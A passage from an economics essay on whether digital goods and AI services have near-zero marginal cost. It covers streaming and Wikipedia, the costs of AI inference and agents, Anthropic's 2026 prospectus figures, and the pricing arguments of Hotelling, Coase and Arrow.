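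This is weak evidence that cheaper service did no harm. A count of daily users includes everyone who opens the app, even if it loads slowly or they soon leave. The tests may also have covered only some countries, and the number of users might have grown faster without the tests. Still, Snap found ways to spend less on people in poor countries without driving them away in large numbers, which suggests that a basic version of the service costs well under 85 cents.

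A small cost of serving each user can determine who gets good service even when users pay nothing, which matters for post-scarcity in the weak sense.

### When the visitor is a machine

The cost of a visit also depends on what the visitor asks for. Most Wikipedia readers, for example, look at a fairly small number of popular pages, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, keeps copies of those pages in data centres around the world. A reader in Singapore gets a popular article from a nearby machine, but a request for an obscure page has to travel to one of the foundation's main data centres, which costs more.

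Crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, often gather text and images for training AI models. Unlike human readers, they visit obscure pages as readily as famous ones. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth it used for downloads of images, videos and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, which it attributed mostly to automated programs. Bots made about 35 per cent of page views but caused 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive to serve.

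Wikipedia's articles are still non-rival, but crawlers use server time and bandwidth that donors pay for. The marginal cost of serving Wikipedia was near zero partly because human readers tend to request the same pages at the same time. A crawler that requests every page once costs much more per page to serve.

### What the user pays

A platform's accounts leave out what users pay for their phones, data plans and electricity. One commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen estimated the cost of sending a DVD-quality film, about 6 gigabytes, to a mobile phone in Britain in 2012. The publisher would pay about $1.44 to put the film on Amazon's servers and deliver it once, and the viewer would pay about $7.77 for mobile data. Once the film was uploaded, the next viewer would cost the publisher only 72 cents but would still pay $7.77 for data. The commenter put the additional cost of a smartphone and its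 contract at about £400 a year.

Data is much cheaper now, and many people have plans with no practical limit, so one more film adds nothing to their current month's bill. People also use the same phone for work, banking and calls to their families, so it would be wrong to attribute its whole cost to one app. Adding another service to a phone that someone already owns therefore costs little. Reaching a person with no phone or no signal may take a handset, a contract and perhaps a new mast, any of which costs far more than Snap's $3.40 a year.

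Streaming also uses little electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2020 that an hour of Netflix used about 0.077 kilowatt-hours. The viewer's device used 72 per cent of that, the networks 23 per cent and the data centres only 5 per cent. If electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the hour costs a little over one cent, of which the data centres account for 0.06 cents. The choice of screen affects electricity use far more than anything Netflix does, since a large television uses about a hundred times as much power as a phone.

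Even one cent an hour probably overstates the cost of the extra electricity used by one more hour of viewing. A home router draws almost the same power whether or not anyone is watching, and so does much of the equipment in a phone network. The agency's figure is an average that spreads this constant use over all the data. It is too low only when evening traffic fills the network and the operator has to install more equipment, which then draws power all day.

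Power is also a small part of the cost of delivering video. An hour of high-definition video uses about 3 gigabytes, which would cost about 25 cents in bandwidth at Signal's price, roughly twenty times the cost of the electricity. Netflix pays much less per gigabyte than Signal because it is large and has its own equipment inside many internet providers' networks.

### Costs that keep halving

Newman disputes Anderson's case for free services, arguing that a cost that keeps halving never reaches zero. A cost that fell by a fixed amount each year wouldn't reach zero either, Newman adds, because computing needs metal, sand, petroleum and electricity, and none of these is available free in unlimited amounts.

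Newman is right that a cost that keeps halving never reaches zero, but it can become too small to matter to a company with a billion users. If a service costs $1 per user per year and that cost halves annually, after ten years it costs about a tenth of a cent per user, or about $1 million for a billion users. After twenty years, serving a billion users costs less than $1,000 a year. A company's total bill is the cost per use multiplied by the number of uses, so whether a falling cost matters depends on how fast each is changing.

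Newman compares Anderson's rounding down to an embezzlement scheme in reverse. The embezzler gets rich by taking a tiny amount from each of a million transactions, while a firm that rounds its costs down to zero loses a tiny amount on every transaction, and loses more as it becomes more popular. This is a strong argument at Snap's scale, where 85 cents per user added up to $405 million a quarter. It is weaker for very small costs, because rounding down is rational when collecting the money would cost more than the money is worth. Signal, for example, pays under a dollar for a million server requests, and billing people for them would cost more than the servers do.

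Both sides of this dispute used YouTube as their example. Anderson used it to show that video had become too cheap to meter. Newman quotes the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, who replied in a review that "close enough to free" multiplied by 75 billion views is still a very large number. At a tenth of a cent per view, the bill would be $75 million, and at half a cent it would be $375 million. Outsiders had to guess what Google, YouTube's owner, was paying. The bank Credit Suisse estimated that YouTube would lose about $470 million in 2009, while a later estimate was $174 million.

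By 2014 YouTube had more than a billion users a month, and its costs of about $4 billion a year used up all its revenue. Newman describes the whole $4 billion as the cost of streaming, which is almost certainly too high because YouTube also gives a large share of its advertising revenue to the people who make the videos. Even with those payments included, the cost was under $4 a year for each monthly user. YouTube's advertising revenue grew to about $36 billion in 2024. Its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish YouTube's costs, so outsiders can't tell what one more view costs today. The example supports Newman's claim that the total bill is large and Anderson's claim that a company can grow large enough to pay it.

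Newman also points to Amazon's business of renting out computing power, which was earning half of the company's operating income in 2015. If Anderson were right both that processing and bandwidth cost nothing and that competition drives prices down to cost, Amazon couldn't make money from them. Its profit counts against the two claims taken together but doesn't show which is false, since Amazon could profit from a service that costs very little to provide if it had few competitors.

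Bandwidth prices suggest that limited competition is part of the explanation. Newman reports Anderson's view that the cost of bandwidth halves every nine months. In 2012 the commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen put Amazon's starting price for delivering data at 12 cents a gigabyte. At that rate, the price would have fallen to about 0.0003 cents by late 2023, when Signal was paying 8.5 cents. The comparison is rough because the two prices are for different services and customers, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. The technical cost of moving data did fall steeply over those years, but falling costs don't automatically benefit the people who use a service. Whittaker and Lund's explanation is that a few large companies own the data centres and cables, and everyone else has to rent from them.

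Email is a better case for Anderson, because its cost is low enough to change how people behave even though it isn't zero. Another commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen recalled experts insisting that email was not really free, because somebody had to write the messages and keep the address lists up to date. They were right, but they didn't foresee spam. The commenter put the cost of a billion emails at $26, a price at which it pays to write to everyone in a country in the hope of a handful of replies. A second commenter replied that spammers often send their messages from hijacked computers, so their costs are low partly because the owners of those computers pay for much of the traffic.

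### The exception of broadcasting

Newman allows one possible case of truly zero marginal cost, traditional radio and television. A transmitter uses the same power however many families tune in, and each family pays for its own set and electricity. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1958 that the true marginal costs of one extra family tuning in "are literally zero".

Broadcasting to one more listener costs nothing only within range of the transmitter. A village behind a mountain needs another mast, which costs the same however many villagers listen. Newman also limits the zero-cost exception to one-way media, because a service that responds to each person separately has to do some work for each one.

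Each additional viewer of online video adds to the cost of the service, even when everybody is watching the same thing. Suppose 10 million people watch a two-hour football match over the internet. Each viewer usually receives a separate stream, which at 5 megabits per second comes to 4.5 gigabytes. At the price Signal pays for bandwidth, the match would cost about 38 cents per viewer, or $3.8 million in total. A large streaming company might pay a tenth of that. It can reduce long-distance traffic by keeping copies of the stream close to viewers, but it still has to send a separate copy over the last stretch to each home. A television station would reach the same 10 million people with the signal it already sends. Moving from broadcast television to streaming gives viewers a choice of what to watch and when, but it raises the marginal cost of serving them.

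## Does an AI service have near-zero marginal cost?

A streaming company can send every viewer the same film file, but an AI company has to generate each answer after somebody asks the question. Most AI services run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers train a model once, at a cost that *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts between $1 million and $400 million. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, which is as non-rival as a song. Using that file to answer a request, which engineers call inference, takes a new calculation on chips that can't do other work in the meantime.

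### How a model writes an answer

Language models handle text in tokens, small pieces that are often parts of words. A model processes all the tokens of a question in a single pass. It then writes the answer one token per pass, so an answer of 300 tokens, a little over 200 words, takes about 300 passes.

In research for investors, PitchBook (2026) attributes most of the expense to memory. On every run, the chips must read the whole model from a scarce and costly type of memory, along with a record of the conversation that grows with each token. Prices reflect this expense. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, charges five times as much for the tokens its Opus model writes as for those it reads, and the ratio is six for two of OpenAI's models.

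Du describes tokens as goods that a buyer can neither store nor resell, unlike an e-book. That is true of the machine time used to generate text, but the finished text is an ordinary digital good. A company that pays for an AI translation of a manual can send it to a million customers for almost nothing. If each customer has a different question, however, the AI has to generate a separate answer for each one.

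### Sharing a machine

Reading all of a model's weights to produce one token for only one customer would be very expensive. AI companies therefore process many requests in a batch, so that one reading of the weights serves them all.

Suppose a machine with eight AI chips rents for $18 an hour and can read 10,000 gigabytes of memory a second. The model's weights take up 200 gigabytes and the record of each conversation takes up 1 gigabyte. If reading memory is the only bottleneck, the cost depends on the batch like this:

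| Requests at once | Data read per run | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 GB | 50 | about $100 |
| 10 | 210 GB | 48 | $10.50 |
| 100 | 300 GB | 33 | $1.50 |
| 400 | 600 GB | 17 | $0.75 |

Batching cuts the cost more than a hundredfold, but can't bring it below 50 cents per million tokens. A larger batch spreads the cost of reading the weights over more tokens, but the machine must still read a gigabyte of the conversation's own data for each token. This limits it to 10,000 tokens a second, which sets the 50-cent minimum.

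The 101st customer does not raise the machine's rent, but each run now reads 301 gigabytes instead of 300, so the other 100 customers wait about a third of one per cent longer. Once the memory is full, the next customer has to queue or the company has to rent another machine.

These figures also hold only if the machine is always busy. If it runs batches of 100 for half the day and sits idle the rest, a million tokens cost $3 instead of $1.50. Work from customers who can wait can fill the idle hours, which is one reason to offer them a discount, as Anthropic does.

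Spare capacity also has a higher opportunity cost for an AI service than for a website. A video server has few other uses at four in the morning, but an AI chip can help train the next model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said in early 2025 that it moved machines from answering requests to research and training at night, when fewer people were using its service.

### What a short chat costs

Electricity is a tiny part of the cost. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to Gemini, its AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million such prompts would cost $36. AI chips used 58 per cent of the energy, and ordinary processors and memory used 25 per cent. Idle machines kept ready for a rise in demand used 10 per cent, and cooling and other overheads used the rest. Altman's June 2025 essay gave a similar figure of 0.34 watt-hours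 for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain the method.

Google's figure is the energy used by the median prompt, so a small number of very long prompts could pull the average well above it. Google also said that this figure had dropped 33-fold in a year.

An AI service spends more on chips than on power. DeepSeek reported that on one day in late February 2025, its models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, using an average of about 1,800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day cost $87,072. Assigning the whole cost to the output tokens gives about 52 cents per million, or 0.016 cents for a 300-token answer.

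Prices are much higher still. According to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, a 200-token question with a 300-token answer costs a business customer about a third of a cent.

| Short chat with a 300-token answer | Cents |
|---|---|
| Electricity, from Google's 2025 median | 0.0036 |
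| Chip rent, from DeepSeek's 2025 figures | 0.016 |
| Price, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2026 | 0.34 |

The three rows describe different companies and models, so the ratios between them are rough. Sonnet 5.5 may well cost more to run than DeepSeek's 2025 models, and its price also has to help pay for staff, training and profit. Still, the table gives some idea of how far costs could fall if Altman is right that the cost of intelligence will settle close to the cost of electricity. On these figures, power makes up about a quarter of the rent, so free chips and buildings would cut the cost of a short answer to roughly a quarter.

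The marginal cost of answering short text questions is near zero. Answering a thousand of them a year for one user would cost about 16 cents in chip rent, while Snap spends about $3.40 a year on infrastructure for each daily user. Even if the real cost is ten times higher, a text chat is about as cheap to supply as a photo-sharing app.

### What a long task costs

Companies increasingly sell agents, in which a model works through a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and checking the results. An agent's costs are very different because the model has to take account of everything that came before at each step.

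Suppose an agent repairs a fault in a program in 100 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to its record, of which the model writes 500 and the rest are files and test results. By the last step the record is 200,000 tokens long. Because the model rereads the record at each step, it takes in 10.1 million tokens over the whole task, which cost $20.20 at Sonnet 5.5's prices. The 50,000 tokens it writes cost 50 cents.

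Developers avoid most of this expense by caching, or saving the model's work on text it has already read. Anthropic charges less for input that a customer reuses. If the discount is 90 per cent, the repair costs $2.88, which is still about 850 times the price of the short chat. A task with twice as many steps would cost $9.76, more than three times as much, because the model rereads a longer record at each added step.

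Real jobs can be much larger than a short chat. Sacra describes a search of biological data in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, enough for 420,000 short chats. At Opus 5.5's list price of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, the job would cost between $840 and $4,200 before any discount for reused text.

The cost of one more user is a poor measure for AI because usage can vary so much between users. A heavy Snapchat user might cost only ten or twenty times as much as a light one, since the hours in a day limit how many videos a person can watch. But a person with AI agents can set hundreds of them to work overnight. Sacra notes that spending can grow with the number, length and difficulty of tasks without matching growth in users.

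### How fast token prices have fallen

OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020. In February 2025 Google charged 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 600-fold drop for a far better model. GPT-4 is a better comparison for measuring the price of a given ability, because Flash beats it on most benchmark tests. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, 300 times the price of Flash less than two years later.

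Du estimates that the price of AI of equal quality fell by 99.3 per cent between early 2023 and the end of 2025, equivalent to halving every four or five months. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability test used.

Customers don't see falls like these on their bills, partly because they move to better models as these appear. Du sorted models into price tiers to see what happened within each:

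| Tier | Time for the price to halve | Share of the variation that the trend explains |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1.10 years | 19 per cent |
| Middle | 1.55 years | 31 per cent |
| Flagship | 3.59 years | 3 per cent |

The trend for flagship models explains almost none of the variation in their prices, so the 3.59-year figure means very little. Du attributes the flat flagship prices to the premium that developers charge for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Du's method may also account for some of the flatness, because it defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, and a model whose price falls to $5 drops out of the group. The tiers also overlap in practice, since Du's example for the middle tier starts with GPT-4 at $30.

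Anthropic's prices are a simpler example. Du lists Claude Opus at $15 per million input tokens. Opus 5.5 now costs $4, but Anthropic has added a more capable model, Fable 5.1, at $10. The price has fallen by only a third for customers who always buy the best model, and by much more for those satisfied with last year's capability.

Most of the decline came from better software and model design. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network. One DeepSeek model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which cuts the calculation 18-fold. Du attributes essentially the entire fall in cost to advances like this and none of it to cheaper chips, which is probably too strong. Du's estimate is whatever remains after accounting for chips and other inputs, and because the data are list prices, it may also include shrinking profit margins.

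It is also unclear whether prices will keep halving at this speed. Du's index of the quality a dollar buys rose about fourfold during 2024, but only 3.5 per cent during 2025. Price cuts continued in 2026, when Anthropic estimated that its own cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

The economist Brad DeLong (2026), drawing on the writer Paolo Perrone, thinks inference is very unlikely ever to become a low-marginal-cost business. The fall in the price of a fixed level of ability is already hard to reconcile with that view. DeLong could still be right about the business as a whole if customers keep putting their savings toward stronger models and longer tasks.

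### The same model from several sellers

Outsiders can't tell from falling prices what it costs a company to serve a request, because they don't know how much of the price is profit. Open-weight models offer a way around this because their developers publish the weights, so any firm with suitable machines can download them and sell the model's answers. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and Sacra lists the American firm Fireworks among the companies that run it for customers.

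A host like Fireworks has no training cost to recover on Kimi K3. Other hosts can run the same model, so Bertrand competition should push the price down until it just covers the machines, power, staff and an ordinary profit. The price of an open-weight model is therefore a rough ceiling on the cost of serving it.

The ceiling doesn't hold if hosts sell at a loss. An investor-funded host may do so for years to win customers, and PitchBook warns that cutting prices without better hardware or fuller machines reduces the seller's margin. Hosts may also save money by running a compressed version of the model that gives slightly worse answers, in which case the sellers are not offering quite the same product.

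In March 2026, Du collected the prices of 318 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, and scored each developer's models on quality per dollar, with the best value on the market set to 1. Models from Meta, which publishes their weights, averaged 0.26, OpenAI's averaged 0.12 and Anthropic's 0.04. On this measure, Meta's models offered about six times as much quality per dollar as Anthropic's.

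That gap is too large to be a fair estimate of Anthropic's profit margin. Du's score is the same for a model that earns 40 points at one cent and a model that earns 80 at two cents, but a customer whose problem needs an 80-point model can't solve it with two 40-point ones. The measure therefore favors small, cheap models. The two models with the best value cost one cent per million input tokens, so either could read a 130,000-token novel for about a tenth of a cent.

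DeepSeek's accounts for one day in 2025 are better evidence because they give both cost and price. At the full list price of R1, its reasoning model, the day's traffic would have brought in $562,027, more than six times the chip rent. DeepSeek said it earned much less because many people used its app for free and others paid discounted rates. The comparison also leaves out the costs of staff and training. Even so, running R1 cost far less than its list price.

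OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek began selling its own reasoning model, R1, at 55 cents. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, because no firm could profitably sell reasoning at 55 cents if it were expensive to supply. That inference is weak by itself, since DeepSeek might have been losing money, but the company's cost figures suggest that it wasn't losing money on serving. Reasoning still costs more per answer, because the model writes far more tokens before answering.

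### What Anthropic's accounts show

In October 2026 Anthropic published the accounts of a leading AI company in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling its shares to the public. Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.286 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the bill for computing in its title. An amended prospectus in November added the third quarter. The first two computing figures below follow from the half-year total and the 64 per cent rise between the quarters:

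| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | 72 cents |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | 48 cents |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents |

The expense in the last column includes computing that Anthropic uses for purposes other than serving customers, such as developing new models. Sacra therefore warns against treating the column as the cost of serving customers, or the remainder as Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells. The computing used to serve customers cost at most 55 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half.

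Outsiders disagree about how much lower the true figure is. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $2.4 billion as the half-year cost of the tokens Anthropic served and $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure for research. These add up to $12.1 billion, well over the $8.945 billion total, so at least one of them must cover something else. If the $2.4 billion is right, serving took about 15 cents of each dollar. DeLong reconstructs an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from about 38 per cent to over 70 per cent within a year, which would put the cost below 30 cents.

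Anthropic's prospectus doesn't disclose enough to settle whether its AI service has near-zero marginal cost. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that it gives neither the number of tokens Anthropic processed nor its cost per token. They want regulators to require both, just as oil companies must already publish their average cost of producing a barrel. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how much of its contracted computing capacity is in use.

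The changes between quarters reveal more than the totals. From the first quarter to the second, Anthropic's revenue grew by $6.8 billion and its computing bill by $2.2 billion, or 32 cents of computing for each extra dollar of revenue. From the second to the third, revenue grew by $5.4 billion and the bill by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each extra dollar. Both figures include training, and price cuts held down third-quarter revenue, so neither is a clean measure of marginal cost.

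Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that has leased its planes and has to pay for them whether or not the seats are full. Another passenger costs little while there are empty seats. In the third quarter Anthropic ran short of capacity and spent $5 billion on short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, describe short-term computing as what the company buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. Two of its agreements, both with SpaceX, total about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them with 90 days' notice.

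Short-run marginal cost can therefore be higher than long-run marginal cost, whereas for a website with half-empty servers it is usually lower. When nobody has a spare machine, the cost of one more request is set by the market price of the last available machine. This problem is rare for other digital goods, because an online shop that runs out of server space can usually rent more at the ordinary price.

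Anthropic guards against shortages with long contracts, which turn a cost that rises with use into one it has to pay anyway. By late 2026 it had commitments of about $895 billion, some running to 2045, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If customers left, the marginal cost of serving the rest would drop to almost nothing, but Anthropic would be in serious trouble. Much of its revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or cancel at short notice.

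### Usage limits and metered plans

People can send as many Signal messages and open as many Wikipedia pages as they like, but AI companies limit how much even paying customers can use. Anthropic's Claude Pro plan costs $20 a month, and the Max plans, at $100 and $200, mainly buy a larger allowance. At list prices, the Pro fee would buy about seven of the 100-step repairs described above.

Usage limits alone are weak evidence of a high marginal cost. Software firms with almost no cost per copy also sell basic and premium versions, because this lets them charge more to customers who will pay more. An AI company could limit usage for the same reason, to move keen users to the $200 plan.

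Other evidence suggests that each use of an AI service has a real cost. The largest customers don't get a flat price. Businesses on Anthropic's self-service plan pay $20 a month for each employee, plus a charge for every token. About 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from charges that rise with use. Users also noticed shortages. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, reports that the company had five major outages in March 2026, and that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, complained of exhausting a five-hour allowance in under 90 minutes. It adds that Anthropic couldn't simply move chips over from training because it might then lose the race to build the next model.

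Metering passes the cost to customers, and some have objected. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes "sticker shock" among American companies, and Altman told CNBC that companies' worry about the cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Few companies would complain this way if the service cost almost nothing to use.

Short chats, by contrast, are cheap enough to give away. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, many of whom paid nothing, and OpenAI has been testing advertisements on its free version. Advertising funds Snap and YouTube, and it could also cover the cost of short chats if the estimate of 16 cents for a thousand short answers is right.

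### The cost of mistakes

Using an AI agent for a task costs a firm more than the computing bill. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm choosing between an employee and an AI agent for each task. The agent has a training cost spread over everything it does, an operating cost for each use, and a charge for risk, which covers unreliable work, breaches of the rules and harm to the firm's reputation. Once the firm counts all of these, it may choose the employee even when the agent is cheaper to run.

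Suppose an agent's task costs $3 in tokens, and one task in 200 contains a mistake that costs $1,000 to fix. Mistakes then add an average of $5 to the cost of each task, more than the tokens do. If token prices halve, the firm saves $1.50 per task, but the $5 stays the same. The $5 is an ordinary marginal cost, since a thousand more tasks lead to about five more mistakes.

A firm can pay somebody to catch the errors first, but a reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each task also adds $5 per task. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, argue that when firms hand work to agents, the costs of verification and governance grow with the number of tasks. They run a company that builds infrastructure for such agents, and they are optimistic that firms can write tests once and reuse them. They say their argument depends on this. If people have to check each new combination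 of agents from scratch, cheap execution doesn't make the whole job cheap.

Employees also make mistakes, and Banerjee and colleagues count human error, absence and turnover among the costs of employing people. Liability may therefore be no reason to prefer a person to an agent, but it is a reason to doubt that an agent's work will become as cheap as a copied file, because the seller of a song doesn't have to compensate anyone for what happens after someone plays it.

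More reliable models would shrink this cost. If only one task in 2,000 went wrong, the mistakes in the example would add 50 cents instead of $5. Rare mistakes could still be hard to insure, because an insurer relies on them not happening all at once. Copies of one model can all make the same error at the same time, which is less likely with a large group of employees. According to Sacra, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that liabilities from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance.

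## If another copy costs almost nothing, who pays for the first one?

Suppose a company spends $10 million creating a language-learning program, and each copy costs one cent to deliver. A million people want the program. If the company charges one cent, it collects $10,000, which covers delivery but none of the $10 million. To break even, it has to charge its average cost, $10.01 per copy.

That price needlessly excludes some people. Say the first million are keen learners who would pay up to $12, and another million casual learners would pay up to $5. The casual learners won't buy at $10.01, although a copy is worth $5 to each of them and costs one cent to supply. Together they miss out on $4.99 million of benefit, and nobody else gains from their exclusion.

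| Price | Copies sold | Revenue | Total cost | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 2 million | $20,000 | $10.02 million | loses $10 million |
| $5 | 2 million | $10 million | $10.02 million | loses $20,000 |
| $10.01 | 1 million | $10.01 million | $10.01 million | breaks even |
| $12 | 1 million | $12 million | $10.01 million | earns $1.99 million |

No single price both serves everybody and pays for the program, even though the program is worth $17 million to its users and costs about $10 million. This is a problem for anyone who expects competition to push the price of digital goods down to marginal cost, because at that price the company that wrote the program goes bankrupt.

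### Two sellers of the same file

If a second firm gets the file and sells identical copies, the two firms in Bertrand's model undercut each other until the price is one cent. The copier loses nothing because it never paid for the lessons, but the original company loses its $10 million. If the second firm instead spends $10 million on a program that learners think is just as good, the price still falls to one cent and both firms lose their money. A firm that expects this won't write the second program, so the first firm has the market to itself and can charge $12.

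Newman argues from this that selling at marginal cost is rational only in the very short run, since a firm that never recovers its fixed cost eventually has to close. Economists developed the theory of marginal-cost pricing to predict how a firm's price changes when its circumstances change, and Newman thinks people who predict free goods misuse it to forecast price levels over many years. Accounting studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that most firms include a share of their fixed costs in their prices.

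Advocates of free goods answer that every industry with large fixed costs has the same problem. Techdirt's *Saying You Can't Compete With Free Is Saying You Can't Compete Period* (2007) compares a $100 million factory that makes cars for $20,000 each with a $100 million film that costs nothing to copy. If competition forces both owners to sell at marginal cost, the car maker charges $20,000, the film maker charges nothing, and each loses $100 million. On this view, the film maker, like the car maker, has to find something people will pay more than marginal cost for.

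The arithmetic is right, but the car maker has protections that the film maker lacks. A rival can't sell the same car without building a factory, while anyone with the file can sell the film. A factory also has limited capacity, so when demand is high the price can stay above $20,000 until somebody builds another, whereas a file can be copied without limit.

Unrestricted copying lowered book prices in nineteenth-century America. Until 1891 American law gave foreign authors no copyright, and publishers raced to print whatever had sold well in England. Varian (2005) reports in *Copying and Copyright* that the first American edition of a popular book had a head start of only days over rival editions. Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* sold for six cents in the United States in 1843 and for $2.50 in England, though part of the difference was probably because the American edition was a pamphlet or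 newspaper and the English one was a bound book.

Some English authors nevertheless earned more from America than from England, because American publishers paid them for advance copies, evidently to get a few days' lead. But those publishers were choosing from books that English readers had already tested and paid for, so the period is weak evidence that authors can do without copyright everywhere.

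Sellers of digital goods can avoid the price war in three main ways. They can make products that customers don't treat as interchangeable, rely on a legal right to stop copying, or grow so large that nobody finds it worthwhile to challenge them.

Copyright is a compromise between paying for the first copy and spreading the later ones. While it lasts, the owner can charge more than marginal cost and some readers go without. Once it ends, anyone can sell the book for the cost of a copy. A longer term makes more books worth writing but keeps each one expensive for longer, and the added incentive shrinks quickly. The United States added 20 years in 1998, and Varian and 16 other economists calculated that at an interest rate of 7 per cent the extra years were worth about a third of one per cent of the value of the first 80. Almost no author would write a book because of that. Congress also extended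 the term for existing works, which needed no incentive because they had already been written.

Wenger worried about how large such businesses could grow. In his example, the pizzeria with the one-cent pizza ended up with a global monopoly. The American economist Hal Varian, who later became Google's chief economist, agrees that technology businesses with large fixed costs and tiny marginal costs are "natural monopolies" in the textbook sense, and that their prices will usually exceed marginal cost. But in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* (2001), he also lists reasons why customers may do better than this suggests. Firms cut prices in the race to become the biggest, as Amazon did. A software company has to persuade people to replace old versions that still work. And a company can lose its lead in a fast-growing market, as WordStar and WordPerfect did after each had dominated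 word processing.

### Hotelling, Coase and the taxpayer

Economists argued about the same problem long before software existed, using bridges and railways. In *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation* (1938, reprinted 1990), the American economist Harold Hotelling revived an argument by the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit. Hotelling maintained that society does best when everything sells at marginal cost, and that taxes on incomes, inheritances and the value of land should cover the fixed costs of railways, power stations and waterworks. He objected to the common belief that "every tub must stand on its own bottom", meaning that each project should pay for itself. He also objected to the toll bridges then returning to New York, because a toll keeps people off a bridge that has room for them.

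Under Hotelling's plan, the government would pay the $10 million for the language program and let all two million learners have it for a cent each. Split among 100 million taxpayers, the $10 million comes to 10 cents per person.

The British economist Ronald Coase published the best-known objection to pricing goods at marginal cost and having taxpayers cover the rest in 1946. He imagined households around a central market, each on its own road. A carrier makes a separate trip to each household but can take extra goods on the same trip at no extra cost. If prices equal marginal cost, households pay only what the goods cost at the market, and taxpayers pay the carrier. Families then have no reason to consider the cost of delivery when deciding how far out to live, and officials have to guess which families would have been willing to pay it.

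Coase added that the plan takes money from taxpayers in general and gives it to people who happen to use goods with high fixed costs. The income tax that funds it also discourages work, much as a toll discourages crossing a bridge. He preferred a two-part price, in which each household pays one fee for the carrier and then the market price for each item. Every extra item still sells at marginal cost, and a household's decision to pay the fee shows whether it thinks the service is worth what it costs.

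Much of the dispute is about how to find out whether a product was worth making. Hotelling thought it absurd to make customers pay for a railway just to learn whether building it had been wise. Coase replied that a government that doesn't know whether the last railway was worth its cost will find it harder to decide about the next one. I find Coase's point stronger for software than for bridges, since software firms launch thousands of products and most of them fail. From two million downloads at one cent, officials could learn that people wanted the language program, but not whether it was worth $12 or 12 cents to each user.

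Coase's remedy only partly fits digital goods. In his example each carrier served one household, so it was obvious who should pay. The $10 million spent on the language program serves all its users. A joining fee of $10 would cover it, but it would keep casual learners away just as a price of $10.01 does. Coase left shared costs like this for later work, and he thought neither Hotelling's plan nor a price equal to average cost was clearly better.

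### Arrow on information

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow applied the problem to knowledge. He reasoned that once somebody has discovered something, everyone should be able to use it for no more than the cost of sending it to them. But free distribution gives nobody a reason to pay for research. A market rewards inventors by letting them keep others from using an invention, so the better the reward works, the less others use the invention.

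Arrow also argued that buyers can't judge what information is worth before seeing it, and have no need to buy it afterward. Research is risky too, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Basic research does worst in a market, because its main users are other researchers, who would have to pay for every result they built on. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't seek a profit, need to finance research. Universities, governments and private individuals were already doing most basic research in 1962.

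He didn't think public funding was easy. Officials have to decide how much to spend without knowing what they will get, and they usually pay researchers for their costs rather than their results, which does little to reward efficiency. Hotelling's plan has the same weakness when applied to new software, because its results are harder to predict than those of a bridge, which a government knows roughly before building it.

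Arrow's paper also gives a reason not to rely on monopolies for new first copies. Suppose a monopolist earns $30 million a year and an invention would raise that to $40 million. The monopolist gains only $10 million by inventing, while an outsider who could license the same invention to a competitive industry might earn the full $40 million. In Arrow's model only the monopolist can invent in its market, so the comparison understates the incentive to invent for a large software firm that fears newcomers.

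### Different prices for different users

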